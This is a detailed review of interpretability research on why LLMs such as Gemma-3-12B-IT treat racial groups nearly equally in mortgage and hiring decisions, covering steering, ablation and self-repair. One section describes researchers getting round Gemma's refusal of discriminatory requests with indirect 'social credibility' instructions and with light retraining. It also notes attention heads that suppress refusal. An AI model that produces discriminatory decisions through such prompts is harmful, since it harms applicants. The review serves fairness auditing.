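The edit lowered Gemma-3-12B-IT's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 73.2% to 69.5%, while the other three models lost at most 1.1 points. It also raised Gemma's overall acceptance rate under realistic prompts from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot explain the whole 13.5-point rise. Bringing White candidates up to the rate for Black candidates raises the average by half the racial gap. Even if Gemma had 12-point gaps for both race and gender, closing both this way would raise the average by only about 12 points. The edit therefore seems to have made Gemma more likely to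 accept any candidate. By the formula above, this general increase would shrink a gap by only about a tenth, so it does not explain why the gaps nearly disappeared.

In early tests, Karvonen and Marks set the hidden states' positions along these directions to zero instead of the midpoint. This left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their hidden-state vectors are unusually long.

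### From one task to another

Training against bias can work on one task and fail on another. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks that were more realistic but involved the same 14 professions. Fine-tuning cut the polarisation of the outputs from 0.28 to 0.08 for short reading texts aimed at English learners, but did not reduce it for bedtime stories.

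Gender-neutral wording probably explains some of the earlier improvement, but it may be harder to keep up in stories, which usually need a character the model must refer to somehow. Deleting the gender direction from the original model made its stories less stereotyped, so the encoded associations affect this task too.

Results can also differ between tasks even when the model and résumés stay the same. Keita and colleagues found that average salary estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions of their résumés in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role. Job recommendations for men tilted only slightly towards management.

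### Deliberate attempts to create a gap

Tripathy and Buckmann also tried to make Gemma discriminate in mortgage decisions. They looked for altered instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names while leaving approvals for White-associated names roughly unchanged. They then tested the four best on 500 pairs of applications with new names and finances.

| Altered instruction | Approved, White names | Approved, Black names | Black rate as a share of White rate |
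|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% | 27% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 11% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 91% |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's as initial evidence of discrimination. By that standard, the first three instructions produced a serious disparity and the fourth did not. The gap under the fourth instruction was nine applicants out of 500. By McNemar's test, that gap would be statistically significant only if the two names led to different decisions in no more than 15 pairs, and Tripathy and Buckmann do not report how many pairs differed.

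Equal approval rates under one instruction do not guarantee equal rates under another. This is a risk for lenders, because someone could introduce a large disparity without changing the model. Tripathy and Buckmann note that none of the instructions explicitly encourages racial bias, and conclude that prompts can exploit the model's internal racial differences.

These results are weaker evidence that Gemma was already biased against Black applicants. An instruction can make a name relevant to a decision without mentioning race, so the model may just be following the instruction. An equally thorough search for instructions that disadvantage White-associated names would be a useful comparison. If that search produced equally large gaps, the experiment would show that Gemma can follow discriminatory instructions in either direction.

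Refusals can also hide unequal treatment. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can give biased answers when they do not refuse.

Very light retraining also produced a gap in Gemma's approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann trained the model to deny applicants with Black-associated names, and the effect carried over to names that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that Gemma encodes something Black-associated names share. But the retraining itself taught the model to deny these applicants, so the result does not show that it already had a latent bias against them.

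The experiment lacks a control that applies the same training to an arbitrary split of the names. If Gemma learned to deny a randomly chosen half of the names just as quickly, the ease of retraining would be little evidence about race. A random split cannot be tested on new names, though, because nothing determines which half a new name belongs to. Splitting names by first letter, or by how common they are, could allow that test. Tripathy and Buckmann compared names within the same racial group in their steering experiments, but not in this one.

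Training the model to deny White-associated names would be another good control. If an existing bias made the original training easier, this reversed version should need more training or produce a smaller gap.

Most lenders have no reason to train a model to discriminate, so accidental changes are a more realistic concern. Tripathy and Buckmann cite work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning for other purposes weakened a model's safety training. The equivalent test for mortgages would be to fine-tune Gemma on ordinary lending documents and then repeat the name audit.

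### Should audits include hidden states?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that regulators should not rely on output audits alone. They propose steering models along group differences at the layers where decisions are most sensitive, to check that outcomes do not systematically change. They also want tests of whether equal treatment withstands hostile prompts, fine-tuning and changes to the model's architecture.

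In support, they quote Article 10 of the EU AI Act as calling for "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases". They describe the article as dealing with data governance, so this phrase alone does not require anyone to inspect hidden states. They also cite DP5/22, a discussion paper from UK financial regulators including the Bank of England, for the aim that AI should be "appropriately transparent and explainable". A discussion paper does not set binding rules, and this aim could be met in many ways.

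A steering test would need a limit on steering strength, because strong enough steering can flip the decisions of a model that does not normally use race. A model could also pass the test but treat groups unequally on other tasks. Steering did not reliably flip the mortgage decisions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the same model showed racial gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and in the neighbourhood audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

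Tests of whether equal treatment survives fine-tuning have a similar difficulty. Any model that can learn a new task can probably learn to discriminate, so every useful model would fail a test that allows unlimited training. It would be more informative to compare how much training a model needs to produce a racial gap with how much it needs to learn an unrelated rule.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the evidence for a link between internal measures and harm as mixed. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes that output measures may predict harm better than internal measures do.

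Karvonen and Marks tried to predict which models would become biased under realistic prompts from the models' internal features. They examined the sparse-autoencoder features that most influenced the answer, about a quarter of the way through each model. Models in which more of these features related to race or gender seemed to develop larger gaps between groups. But the researchers had few models and many possible ways to analyse them, could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, and drew no firm conclusion.

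At present, an output audit that uses the lender's own prompts, documents and task detects unequal treatment more directly. Finding the gaps of up to 12 points with realistic hiring prompts required no access to hidden states. Reading the model's stated reasons is a poor substitute. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning they checked, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic cue had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

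The best argument for also testing a model's internals is that no output audit can cover every prompt. Even if internal tests are too unreliable to pass or fail a model, they could help auditors decide which attributes and prompts to examine more closely.

### Is it unfair to encode a group?

A model that encodes race without using it to make decisions has not yet treated anyone unfairly, just as a loan officer has not treated an applicant unfairly by noticing that the applicant is Black. Someone worried about future misuse might still prefer a model without this information, since making a model discriminate by race, whether through instructions or retraining, requires some way to tell the groups apart.

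Removing the information has drawbacks. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the information may support legitimate personalisation or improve performance on related tasks. For example, a model that checks a bank's past decisions for discrimination has to recognise which groups the applicants belong to. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Literature review bias in supervised machine learning* notes that demographic data can help to reduce bias, for instance by identifying doubtful predictions for a person to review. Sun and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a model may give less biased answers when it represents race.

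Removing race would not guarantee fairness either. Bank Underground's *Bias, fairness, and other ethical dimensions in artificial intelligence* (2023) warns that removing protected characteristics from a model's input data does not prevent bias, because other features can stand in for them. Llama's treatment of minority neighbourhoods is an example, since those applications contained no names.

An encoded link between race and creditworthiness would be more worrying than encoded race alone. Researchers could look for one by comparing the racial difference vector μ_l with a credit vector c_l, the average hidden state for applicants with high credit scores minus the average for those with low scores:

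name effect in credit terms = (μ_l · c_l) / (c_l · c_l)

A value of −0.02 would mean that changing a White-associated name to a Black-associated one moves the hidden state 2% as far along this direction as lowering the credit score from high to low. A value near zero would suggest that the model encodes the difference between the names, but not as a difference in credit, at least at that layer and along that direction. Names from the same racial group would again provide the baseline.

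## Mechanisms that could produce equal outputs

Greg and Jamal get the same decision if the difference between their final hidden states barely moves the margin. To see what that requires, let w be the readout direction u_A − u_B with each entry multiplied by the learned weight from the final normalisation, and let n be the number of entries in a hidden state (3,840 in Gemma). The margin is then

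M = √n · (w · h) / ‖h‖

Suppose Greg's state is h and Jamal's is h + δ, where δ is short compared with h. Changing the name changes the margin by about

ΔM ≈ √n · (‖δ⊥‖ / ‖h‖) · ‖w‖ · cos θ

Here δ⊥ is the part of δ perpendicular to h, and θ is the angle between δ⊥ and w. The rest of δ only changes the state's length, which the normalisation undoes. The margins match if cos θ is zero, but the letters match as long as ΔM is too small to change the sign of M.

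Only the relative length of the difference appears in this formula, so its raw growth to about 1,200 doesn't by itself change the margin. At a relative length of 1%, ΔM is about 0.62 · ‖w‖ · cos θ. If ‖w‖ is 10, a difference pointing along w would shift the margin by 6.2, enough to reverse most decisions. A difference in a random direction, with a typical cosine of 0.016, would shift it by about 0.1, raising the approval chance of an applicant at the threshold from 50% to 52.5%. We should therefore expect near-equal decisions unless something in the model aligns the group difference with the readout.

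An example with three numbers shows how little length matters. Let w be (2, 0, 0) and Greg's final state (20, 40, 20), which gives him a margin of 1.41. Jamal's state could take several forms:

| Jamal's state | Length of the difference | Jamal's margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, −40, 20) | 80 | 1.41 | Approve |
| (16, −40, 20) | 80.1 | 1.17 | Approve |
| (−10, 40, 20) | 30 | −0.76 | Deny |

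The two long differences lie almost entirely in the second number, which has zero weight in w. The short one lies along the first number and causes Jamal to be denied the mortgage. If the second numbers had been 4 and −4 instead of 40 and −40, the first difference would have been a tenth as long, and the two margins would still have been equal (2.43 each).

Gemma's near-equal margins imply that its final states come close to meeting this condition, at least on average. At least six mechanisms could produce this result, and several may operate at once.

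### The name never enters the decision

Attention brings traces of the whole application, including the name, to the last position. The layers that assess the application may respond to the credit score, income and loan but hardly at all to the trace of the name, which leaves nothing to suppress. If this is right, the provisional margins for Greg and Jamal stay equal at every layer, no component shifts the margin in favour of either group, and disabling components doesn't create a gap.

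Evidence from other tasks makes this plausible. The base model in Robbani's survey experiments hardly used demographic identity, even though it had no fairness training. Few mortgage decisions changed with the name, which is also consistent with this explanation. Steering did reverse decisions, but the pushes were many times larger than the natural difference.

The realistic hiring prompts used by Karvonen and Marks are harder to dismiss because they led the same Gemma model to favour Black candidates. Gemma can evidently use race in some decisions, though it may still ignore race on a short mortgage form.

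A test that changes the model's state at a single layer by a naturally occurring amount could miss a real effect. Shih and colleagues copied the state at the last position of a prompt with correct worked examples into a prompt with scrambled ones. Copying the state at one early layer gave less than 2% of the gain from copying the states at that layer and every later one. The examples clearly affected the answer, so most of their influence must have reached the last position at later layers. A mortgage experiment should therefore copy states over ranges of layers before concluding that the name has no effect.

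### Information that the readout ignores

The name might affect the hidden states all the way to the end, but only in directions perpendicular to w. This information could still be useful for later text. For example, if the model went on to write to the applicant, later positions could retrieve it through attention.

In this case, the group difference should keep its relative length in the last layer, and its cosine with w should be near zero. It might still align with the readout vectors of other tokens, such as names or pronouns. Anyone with Gemma's weights could calculate these cosines.

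The weak effect of late steering is good evidence for this, at least near the end of the model. Tripathy and Buckmann added the group difference at layer 46 at up to 40 times its natural size, and few decisions changed. If a typical approved applicant has a margin of 2 and the effect is proportional to the amount added, the difference at its natural size must lower the margin by less than 0.05.

The same kind of vector can matter more in the middle of the model because later layers can turn it towards the readout. *What Drives Representation Steering?*, a study of steering towards or away from refusal, works out how this happens. An attention head reads a state through fixed weight matrices, so a steering vector s adds a fixed term to what the head copies:

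added term = (s ⊙ γ) · W_OV

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, γ holds the normalisation weights and W_OV is the head's combined value and output matrix. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that one vector for Gemma 2 2B and another for Llama 3.2 3B matched no recognisable words when read out directly. The terms that the attention heads produced from them did.

A vector added at layer 46 passes through few attention heads before the readout, while one added at layer 20 passes through many. This could explain why mortgage steering works in the middle layers and fails at the end. It doesn't explain why the middle layers don't turn a difference of *natural* size into a preference for one letter.

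### A decision made in the middle layers

Gemma may evaluate an application in its middle layers and use the later ones mainly to express the result as a letter. Group information that continues to build up after the middle layers would then come too late to affect the result. Tripathy and Buckmann instead see the loss of sensitivity as part of a "double layer of safety", in which the model first learns to ignore the racial signal and then flattens it.

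Steering for unrelated behaviours mostly fails in late layers, so that protection doesn't seem specific to race. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark had already proposed that language models build up features in their early and middle layers, then convert them into predictions. They cited steering and patching experiments on sentiment, truth and simple functions that worked best during the feature-building stage.

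Newer tests mostly agree. *How Far Can You Steer?* searched for the best layer for steering each of seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. In Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, the best layers were all between 35% and 52% of the way through the model. Racial steering in Gemma worked best at layers 18 to 24 of 48, or 38% to 50%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layers were later, at 63% to 70%. The mortgage study also found that Qwen2.5-14B was most sensitive in its later layers. The sensitive depth therefore seems to depend more on the model than on whether the steering concerns race.

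*How Far Can You Steer?* scaled every added vector to 20% of the hidden state's typical length and measured the effects on other behaviours. The average effect was about 0.036 at 42% depth and at most 0.016 at the other depths tested, so being short relative to the hidden states does not alone explain why the late vectors had little effect.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering refusal worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, and that there was more room to reduce refusals than to increase them. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and stormy. The middle layers again worked best, and turning calm prose stormy was easier than the reverse. Steering can therefore be asymmetric when no protected attribute is involved, which weakens the case that Gemma's asymmetry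 is a racial bias.

The pattern has exceptions. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the effective layers depended heavily on the concept. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) predicts them from d′, the distance between two classes' averages divided by the spread within each class. Steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Tripathy and Buckmann could calculate d′ for race in Gemma. If it peaks at layers 18 to 24, that would largely explain where the sensitive layers are. If it is just as high near the final layer, something else must make late steering fail.

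Late steering may also fail because the model has stopped using the edited positions. In models that take images as input, *Line of Sight* (2025) found that deleting everything at the image positions after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the output. Something similar may happen at the positions that hold an applicant's name, but it can't happen at the last position, which the model uses through the final layer.

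Tripathy and Buckmann's retraining experiment conflicts with the strictest version of this mechanism, in which nothing after the middle layers can alter the decision. They changed only layer 37, adding 5,888 trainable numbers to the matrix that determines what attention copies between positions. Of these, 3,840 specify one direction in the hidden state, and the other 2,048 set what the layer adds in response. This made the model deny applicants with Black-associated names, including names it had not seen in training. So a single direction at layer 37 could still detect something these names share, and a change at that layer could still alter the decision. The late layers may have stopped responding to the difference vector while still responding to other changes in the hidden state.

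Steering with a credit vector, which points from low scores to high ones, would help test whether the late layers single out race. They do not if the credit vector loses its effect at the same depth as the racial vector.

### Late components that cancel the signal

Earlier layers might push the margin against Black-associated names, and a later component might push it back by the same amount. Language models do contain components that counteract earlier layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) described suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens, and prediction neurons, which raise it. Lad and colleagues found that suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in the final layers. Later work, such as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), also finds such neurons near the end of newer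 models, including OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that in most models that repeat some layers, both kinds of neuron tend to be in the final block, which runs once.

However, a neuron that lowers the score for "A" lowers it for Greg and Jamal alike, so equalising their treatment requires a component whose effect depends on the name.

Attention heads can respond in this more selective way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two late heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to a name that earlier heads promote as the answer, and make the model less likely to output it. When the researchers replaced the earlier heads' output, the late heads almost stopped attending more to that name than to the other one in the sentence. This is an example of self-repair, in which removing one component changes what others do and so hides part of the damage. *Refusal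 Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found heads in reasoning models that reduce refusal. Those heads oppose a safeguard, so this kind of opposition does not necessarily make a model safer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly the release of an opposition that is always present. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the true-or-false signal in those neurons with a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 reverses it. The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

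E(λ) = own + γ · λ

E is how much the component supports the correct answer, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier neurons, and γ is the slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. In Gemma-2-9B-it, a neuron in layer 38 of 42 lowered the correct answer's margin by 2.1 in the normal model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal, the neuron lowered the margin less and then began to raise it, by up to 3.9. Of the 81 downstream components they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. They had selected components that write words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold generally.

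Base models responded in the same way, so if a name did push Gemma's mortgage margin, some opposition in later layers would be unsurprising even without fairness training. But that opposition can leave much of the gap in place. If earlier layers create a racial gap of 0.4 in the margin, counterweights that oppose 30% of it leave a gap of 0.28. They would have to oppose 95% to reduce it to 0.02. The true-or-false signal remained strong enough despite its counterweights for the models to answer correctly.

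If some components opposed whichever answer was ahead, they would weaken the effect of credit scores as well as race. For the model to treat racial groups equally and still distinguish good credit from bad, those components would have to respond to race specifically.

Late steering gives a partial test of this. Suppose a component in layer 45 raises the margin by 0.1 for Black-associated names to offset a loss of 0.1 in earlier layers. Adding the racial vector at layer 44 would trigger the correction without the original loss. At strength 40, it would raise the margin by 4, which should change many White applicants' denials to approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann saw few such changes at any layer. This is evidence against a simple proportional correction, but it isn't decisive, because denied applicants may have been too far from the threshold, and the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues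 studied stopped responding linearly when the dose went far beyond its natural range.

### A gate that responds to race

Tuning might have taught the model to recognise a protected attribute and then block its influence. If s is how strongly the model recognises race, from 0 to 1, the margin would be

M = f(finances) + (1 − s) · g(name)

Under this mechanism, a clearer cue can produce a smaller gap. Suppose an obvious cue would lower the margin by 0.8 without the gate, but the model recognises it with s = 0.95. The remaining effect is 0.04. If a subtle cue would lower the margin by only 0.4 without the gate, but the model recognises it with s = 0.2, the remaining effect is 0.32.

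Research on refusals shows that models can have something like a gate between recognising a topic and acting on it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined how nine models handle politically sensitive topics and concluded that the two are separate processes with a learned connection between them. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that make this connection in three models. In Qwen3-8B, the sensitive topic became detectable at layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17 appeared to trigger the response, and heads in later layers strengthened it. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened five of the six later heads tested.

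This gate would be easy to miss because it ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct effect on the output, with less than 1% of the total. It also had little control by itself. Replacing its output with its output from a neutral prompt closed only 1.13% of the gap in how likely the model was to give an ordinary answer. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 requests after Frank disabled the corresponding head, and 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads.

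These circuits make a model respond in a certain way when it recognizes a topic, whereas a fairness gate would have to stop the model's recognition of race from affecting its response. The closest evidence on race comes from Sun and colleagues, who reduced biased word associations in a tuned Llama model by making it represent "black" and "white" as racial terms. This is the result we would expect from a gate, but the experiment didn't involve decisions about people.

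Results from decision tasks are mixed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct treated applicants equally in the name audit but denied more applications from minority neighbourhoods. This could happen if a neighbourhood's make-up were less likely than a name to trigger the gate, but the two audits also used quite different prompts. Tonneau and colleagues found the opposite of what a gate would produce in requests for advice, where explicit racial labels often led to gaps and names did not. In hiring, adding details about the company created racial gaps even though the candidates' names were as clear as before.

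Gemma has a safeguard against openly discriminatory requests. It refused when Tripathy and Buckmann told it to deny Black applicants. But when they told it to favour applicants whose "overall presentation", including their name, suggested "social credibility", it approved far fewer applicants with Black-associated names than with White-associated ones. The safeguard seems to depend more on the request than on the applicant's race.

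Research on toxic language suggests that tuning may work through many small changes rather than a single gate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the preferred one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO barely changed the vectors promoting toxic words in GPT-2, although the model produced less toxic text. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested four models and attributed only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction to weaker activity in toxic neurons, and the rest to small shifts across many neurons.

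Google DeepMind tuned Gemma 3 with other methods, so this may not carry over. But if tuning made Gemma's mortgage decisions fairer through thousands of small changes, a search for one responsible component would fail.

### Opposite effects in different applications

A name could help some applicants and hurt others, leaving the average unchanged. For instance, a Black-associated name might raise the margin in one county and lower it in another. Differences in margin would then vary more from pair to pair than when both names come from the same racial group.

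The number of changed decisions limits how large these effects can be near the threshold. A decision changes when the two margins in a pair fall on either side of zero, so

share of decisions that change ≈ density of margins near zero × average size of the difference

Suppose 10% of applications have margins between −0.5 and 0.5, which is a density of 0.1 per unit. The 22 changed decisions are 1.5% of the pairs, so the average difference in margin would be about 0.15 in one direction or the other. A difference of that size would move an applicant at the threshold from a 50% chance of approval to about 54%, a modest change that would still matter to the applicant. Tripathy and Buckmann found no significant differences within credit bands, which makes large opposing effects at different credit scores unlikely. They don't report the same comparison for counties or loan sizes.

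Opposing effects can also disappear from the average hidden state. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this by comparing individual difference vectors with their average:

ratio = average length of the individual differences / length of the average difference

The average length of the individual differences, divided by the length of their average, is 1 if all the differences point the same way and has no upper limit if they cancel. Suppose every name change shifts the state by 1 in a common direction and by 5 along a perpendicular direction, with half of the larger shifts going each way. Each difference has a length of about 5.1, but their average has a length of 1, so we would learn nothing about the larger effect by steering with the average.

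Cancellation can also happen within one application, among components with small effects of opposite signs. The neurons that Martra and colleagues selected appear to have been a mixture of this kind. A model like this would be hard to tell apart from one that doesn't use the name, since any network's weights probably respond to a name at least slightly. The practical difference is that effects that happen to cancel in one prompt may not cancel in the next.

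### Experiments that would separate the mechanisms

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can divide the racial gap in the margin among the components that produced it. For two states of about the same length,

ΔM ≈ (√n / ‖h‖) · Σ_k w · (Δa_k + Δm_k)

where Δa_k and Δm_k are the differences in what attention and the feed-forward step add at layer k. Large terms with opposite signs would point to cancellation. This method sees only direct effects on the output, so it would probably miss a gate like the one in Qwen3-8B.

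Disabling components would detect indirect effects. As with deleting a direction, replacing a component's output with its average for the two applicants is safer than setting it to zero. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, averaging gives a dose of zero, while setting the output to zero can give a very large dose if the two applicants' values barely differ.

Self-repair could still hide the effect of disabling one component. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a backup component u makes up for the loss of a set S:

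repair = m(S disabled) − m(S disabled, u frozen)

Here m is the model's score on the task, and freezing u stops it from responding to the loss. The same comparison on the racial gap would show whether other components had taken over a correction.

Experiments that steer with vectors of matched length should start with the vectors at their natural size. Tripathy and Buckmann ran Gemma in BFloat16, a number format that represents values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Depending on the size of the scores, rounding could hide the small differences in margin that these experiments need to detect at that size, so a more precise format would be safer.

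Tracking a model through tuning requires saved copies from different stages. Researchers without access to a developer's copies could tune an open base model themselves. They would need to start comparing margins by race once the model begins to distinguish good credit from bad.

| Mechanism | Dividing the margin gap among components | Steering at matched lengths | Disabling late components | Copies saved during tuning |
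|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name never enters the decision | All terms near zero | At natural size, race has no more effect than a random direction | No gap appears | No gap at any stage |
| The readout ignores the information | Terms near zero, although component outputs differ by race | Race has an effect only where later layers can convert it | No gap appears | The hidden difference stays perpendicular to w |
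| The middle layers make the decision | No late terms that depend on race | Race and credit lose their effect at about the same depth | No gap appears | The sensitive depth changes little |
| Late components cancel the signal | Large early and late terms with opposite signs | A late push towards one group moves the margin in that group's favour | A gap appears | The gap closes as opposing late terms grow |
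| A gate blocks the signal | Terms near zero, with the gate itself barely visible | A natural-sized push has an effect only with the gate disabled | No gap unless the experimenter also disables the gate | The gap closes as the gate forms |
| Effects cancel across applications | Large terms in single pairs, near zero on average | Vectors from different pairs move the margin in opposite directions | Gaps in single pairs change more than the average does | The average stays near zero while single pairs differ |
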